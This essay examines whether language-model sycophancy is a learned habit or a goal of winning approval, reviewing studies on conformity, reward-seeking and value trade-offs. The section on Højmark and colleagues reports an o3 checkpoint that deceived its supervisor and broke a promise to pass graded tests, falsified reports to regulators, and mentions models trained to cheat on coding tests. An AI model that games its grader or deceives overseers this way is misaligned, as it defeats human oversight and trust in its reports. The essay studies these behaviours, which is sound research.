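Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue for a single process behind sycophancy towards a user and conformity to a group. They propose that a "social emotional signal" S competes with an "information calibration signal" I, and that a model complies when S is larger. Both come from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

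- S = score of the wrong answer with pressure − its score without pressure
- I = score of the right answer without pressure − score of the wrong answer without pressure

The wrong answer's score without pressure appears in both definitions. If we cancel it, S > I just means:

score of the wrong answer with pressure > score of the right answer without pressure

A model yields when, under pressure, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The condition S > I differs only in when we read the right answer's score, so it is nearly the same condition as yielding. We would therefore expect a straight line fitted to S and I to sort most cases correctly, and it did so for 73% to 90% of cases in three models.

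The definition doesn't require S to be social or emotional either. An unattributed "The answer is B" would also raise the wrong answer's score, and Zhang and Chen didn't test a condition without a speaker.

Their other evidence for a single process is modest. Across 15 models, the rate of yielding to a user explained 31% of the variation in the rate of yielding to a group, but this correlation could partly reflect how firmly each model holds its answers. In plots that reduced the models' activity to two dimensions, both kinds of pressure moved it in broadly similar directions, meaning only that the directions were less than 90 degrees apart. In InternLM3 8B, the two shifts ran mainly along different axes.

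Zhang and Chen also report that Qwen2.5 7B often gave in to a group even when nearly certain of the right answer, and conclude that a model can know something without acting on it. But they measured that certainty without group pressure, so it shows what the model held before the group spoke and can't distinguish compliance from acceptance.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad offer better evidence that yielding to users shares a process with deferring to other sources. They used examples of models yielding to users to select 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two open models, then set those weights to zero. The models yielded less to users, but they also followed experts, textbooks and tool results less often, even when these would have corrected a mistake. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

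The same weights did not consistently affect overly positive feedback or validating users' moral views. A wish to be liked would instead suggest that false agreement is closer to flattery than to trust in a textbook. These results fit better with a model that relies too heavily on whatever it reads.

The overlap was only partial, though. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of those weights were also in the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Part of the yielding may therefore be specific to users.

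## Testing whether a model pursues approval

A model that yields to users could have learned either a habit of agreeing or a goal of winning approval. If it learned the habit, approval in training strengthened its tendency to agree, and it now agrees whether or not that wins approval. If it learned the goal, it agrees because it expects agreement to win approval, and it would do something else if that seemed more likely to win it. Only the goal resembles the motive in the textbook definition of normative influence.

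### Two models that agree

Two chat models might both change their answer from London to Edinburgh when a user insists. One, the habit model, agrees whenever a user states a view. The other, the goal model, works out which reply its rater will score highest and gives that one.

Suppose the goal model assigns probability q to the rater liking agreement, and a reply scores 1 if it suits the rater and 0 otherwise. Agreeing then has an expected score of q and disagreeing has 1 − q, so the goal model agrees whenever q is above one half. The habit model's behavior doesn't depend on q.

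| Situation | Habit model | Goal model |
|---|---|---|
| User says Edinburgh, rater probably likes agreement (q = 0.9) | Edinburgh | Edinburgh |
| User says Edinburgh, rater probably dislikes agreement (q = 0.1) | Edinburgh | London |
| User states no view, rater firmly believes it is Edinburgh | London | Edinburgh |

If training contains only cases like the first row, both models earn the same scores, so training cannot favour one over the other.

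A model that pursues approval and has accurate beliefs about raters would also be less agreeable than people might expect. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred a correction to a false reply, and corrections outscored agreement on most of the factual prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. Such a model would therefore usually give the correct answer, London. If a model says Edinburgh, either it has mistaken beliefs about its rater or it isn't trying to get a high rating.

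Telling the model in the prompt that the rater dislikes agreement is the obvious test of whether it pursues approval, but that statement also works as an instruction. A model that does whatever prompts seem to ask would keep its answer when the user disagrees, even if it had no interest in its score.

### What reward leaves behind

Researchers disagree about which of the two we should expect. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described how training on human evaluations could produce a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. She called such a model a sycophant, a much stronger use of the word than the usual one, which describes behaviour. Evaluators make mistakes, she argued, and an honest model loses points when they do. Training can therefore favour a model that aims at approval, since it doesn't lose those points.

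Ajeya Cotra distinguished a sycophant, which seeks approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which pleases its evaluators to serve some other end. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that models might have other aims close to reward that are at least as plausible as seeking reward itself. Even a model that reliably does what wins approval may therefore have a different aim.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model trained with reward need not come to aim at it. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) gives an example, credited to Turner, of an AI that picks up trash by following a rule: if a classifier detects trash near the centre of view, grab it. The AI could have earned every reward it ever received by following this rule, which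 contains no idea of reward. A model could similarly win a lot of approval by following the rule "if the user objects, apologise and switch", which contains no idea of approval.

Turner's point weakens Cotra's argument but doesn't refute it. A model with a simple habit of agreeing with the user scores well when the evaluator shares the user's mistake, but badly when the evaluator knows better. To do well in both cases, the model has to tell them apart, and the more kinds of evaluator it has to distinguish, the more its habit resembles a goal.

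A habit can also spread during training without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small artificial policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the experiment varied how common an irrelevant trait was among good actions. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no action displayed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was. Agreement could have spread among chat models in the same way, for example if agreeable replies also tended to be clearer.

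Steven Byrnes's 2025 account of human approval makes models look less like people. He treats the wish for approval as an inborn drive that works through beliefs about what others think. A person who is alone can feel proud or ashamed just from imagining how a friend would react. The students who stuck to what they had written on a Magic Pad may have felt something similar.

If Heyes is right that approval teaches people to follow norms, people and chat models have similar histories. But if Byrnes is right that a child who learns from approval already wants it, the histories differ in an important way. Preference training doesn't require a model to want approval or to believe anything about the rater.

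Training could still have given the model something like the human drive for approval, or the model could have picked it up from human writing. If so, its behaviour should depend on what it believes about who approves of what. To test this, we would have to change those beliefs without giving the model an instruction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In their main experiments, the grader is an automated process that scores a model's code during reinforcement learning.

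The study kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because models may disbelieve a statement of them or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Someone who saw only its final choice would have concluded that it cared more about users than about its grader.

Researchers trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that described a grader with a certain preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

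Teaching a model one preference was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments, so they gave the grader an opponent. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted one thing and users wanted the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

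grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

The gap would be negative for a model that ignores the grader and serves users, and near zero for a model with a fixed habit.

The researchers used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They paired four authorities with one another: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which they included as an authority that models would have little reason to care about. They applied the method to four checkpoints, none with safety training, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. With three styles, six pairings of authorities and two directions, they had to train 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

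The later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than the early ones did, whichever authority opposed it. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' choices changed much less over training. So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents or more responsive to authority in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises.

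### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more at stake than which quotation marks to use. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

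| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

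The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it much less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more, making it keep the promise even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task done.

This is much better evidence that the model has a goal than its yielding to an objection would be. It is hard to explain as informational influence, because a grader's preference for broken promises isn't evidence that the model never made a promise. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to deceive the supervisor. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was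 striking, but the rates don't depend on it.

A narrow habit would not have produced this pattern either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that a model can cheat on coding tasks from a learned trick, such as always skipping the difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. The trick would stay the same whatever the model believed about its grader. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat did become more sensitive to the grader. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

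To check the method on known cases, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The method correctly identified the first two on all four sets of tasks. The third favoured users over the grader on short problems but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, the method was least reliable at detecting attempts to please users, the kind of approval-seeking that would matter most in a conversation with a user.

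The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) couldn't replicate it when comparing OLMo 3's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one person's project on a training course, so it carries less weight than the o3 study. But it makes reward-seeking a less likely explanation for why, at that stage, Yang and colleagues saw OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions jump by almost 12 points.

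### Why varied training might favour a goal

If habits and goals can earn the same reward, reward alone doesn't explain why a model would acquire a goal. One proposed explanation is that goals work on more kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can make the reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare.

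We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose each kind of task has its own successful habit, and that each habit is at first a million times as likely as asking "what will score well here?" Each round of training uses one kind of task and doubles the weight of every strategy that does well on it. Asking what will score well does well on all of them. After 40 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, we have:

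| Kinds of task | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for asking what scores well | Weight of each habit relative to asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | about 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | about 1 to 1,000 |

Every row uses the same amount of training. With one kind of task, the habit keeps its full advantage over the general strategy. With four, each habit gets only a quarter of the training, while the general strategy gets all of it.

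Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours goals in real models. The o3 results are consistent with that idea but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied training.

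The argument also holds only if learning carries over from one task to another. If practice at guessing what a code grader wants didn't help a model guess what a rater of advice wants, guessing what graders want would lose its advantage as a general strategy. Agreeing with the user is also a fairly general strategy that can be used in almost any conversation, so adding more topics would do little to replace it with the goal of winning approval. Training would have to include many cases where agreement scores badly.

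### Graders, raters and groups

Even if the late o3 checkpoint pursued its grader's approval, that wouldn't establish normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard define normative influence in terms of positive expectations, which lead to good feelings when someone meets them. An automated grader runs tests and returns a score, and nobody is pleased or disappointed. If the definition requires an "other" with feelings, a model that breaks a promise in order to pass a test script isn't under normative influence, however strongly it pursues the score.

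Pursuing a human rater's score isn't the same as wanting to belong, even though the rater has expectations and may well be pleased by a reply. Someone who wants to belong cares who accepts them and whether that acceptance will last, and high marks from strangers are a poor substitute. The definition of reward-seeking doesn't settle whether a model wants to belong, because it covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

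Pursuing a grader's approval could even make a model yield less to users. If the grader checks answers for accuracy and the model has learned this, it should keep answering London no matter how annoyed the user becomes. o3's later checkpoints favored the grader's preferences over users'. A company that found its model was a reward-seeker would therefore still not know whether the model would give way when a user objected.

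The two tendencies can also exist in one model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The London exchange is ordinary chat, so it could come from habit even in a model that pursues reward when it writes code.

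Their method could be adapted to test capitulation. One copy of a chat model would be trained on invented documents saying that human raters give high scores to assistants that stand by correct answers, while users prefer assistants that give way. Another copy would be trained on documents saying the reverse. Both would then answer factual questions and be told "I don't think that's right". If the model backs down out of habit, both copies should still do so. If it aims for high ratings, the second copy should yield more, and if it aims to please the user, the first should. If the model seemed to aim at pleasing users, the experimenter could then test whether yielding depends on the user seeing the reply or returning for another conversation.

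### Being honest, being kind and seeming to be both

Another approach infers a speaker's goals from how the speaker trades them off against each other. Someone who tastes a friend's bad cake has to balance telling the truth against sparing the friend's feelings, and may also care how the remark makes him look. In 2020, Yoon and colleagues published a mathematical model of how people balance these goals. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues fitted it to the choices of language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (2025).

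The speaker privately gives the cake between one and five stars, then picks one of eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The value of a remark to the speaker is:

value = wᵢ × information + wₖ × kindness + wₐ × appearance

Information is the log of the probability that the listener gives to the true number of stars after hearing the remark. Kindness is the number of stars the listener will expect on average. Appearance measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, called φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The higher a remark's value, the more often the speaker should choose it.

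To see how the weights work, leave appearance aside and suppose the cake deserves one star. After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 30% and 2.2 stars, and after "amazing" they are 1% and 4.7 stars. The values are then:

| Weights (information, kindness) | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
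| 0.70, 0.30 | **0.20** | −0.18 | −1.81 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.56 | **0.67** | 0.51 |
| 0.30, 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.18 | **1.91** |

A speaker who cares about being both informative and kind picks the evasive remark, as people with both goals tend to do. Murthy and colleagues worked backward, using how often a speaker chose each remark to infer the weights on these goals that best explain the choices.

Murthy and colleagues first tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that newer versions have since replaced. Without special instructions, the models projected more concern for information than for kindness, especially when they reasoned before answering. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, they put more weight on appearance and projected more kindness, but put little weight on information or on kindness itself. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern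 for sycophancy. However, the models were following an instruction, so the result shows that they can produce the pattern but not that they do so in pursuit of their own goal.

The second experiment is more relevant to learning from approval. It followed two small open models through preference training on either human ratings (HH-RLHF) or synthetic ones (UltraFeedback). Training on the human ratings led to a higher weight on kindness. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data.

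This is some evidence that training on human ratings makes models respond more kindly, which the checkpoint studies could not test because their preference data was mostly synthetic. But HH-RLHF also differs from UltraFeedback in its emphasis on harmlessness, so the human origin of the ratings may not be the cause. In addition, both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and in half the runs the reward model had been trained on parts of both datasets.

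The weights are weaker evidence of goals than their names suggest. They summarise how often a speaker chooses each remark, so a speaker who uses a stock phrase for each star rating could get the same weights as one who thinks about the listener's feelings. Some versions of the question asked what a named person would say, which a model can answer from its knowledge of how people talk. The fitting procedure also allows for only three goals, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these may not best describe language models.

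The appearance weight measures how much a speaker cares about projecting a certain balance between informativeness and kindness. It sounds closest to a wish for approval, but a speaker may want to appear blunt. In people, the weight was highest when they were trying to be informative (0.62) and lowest when they were trying to be kind (0.44).

The equation in its present form also cannot distinguish the habit model from the goal model. In it, more stars always please the listener more, so it cannot represent a baker who hates flattery and wants harsh criticism. A speaker who wanted this baker's approval would say "terrible", while one with a habit of softening bad news would still say "not amazing". To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to vary what the listener likes and measure kindness by that listener's preferences.
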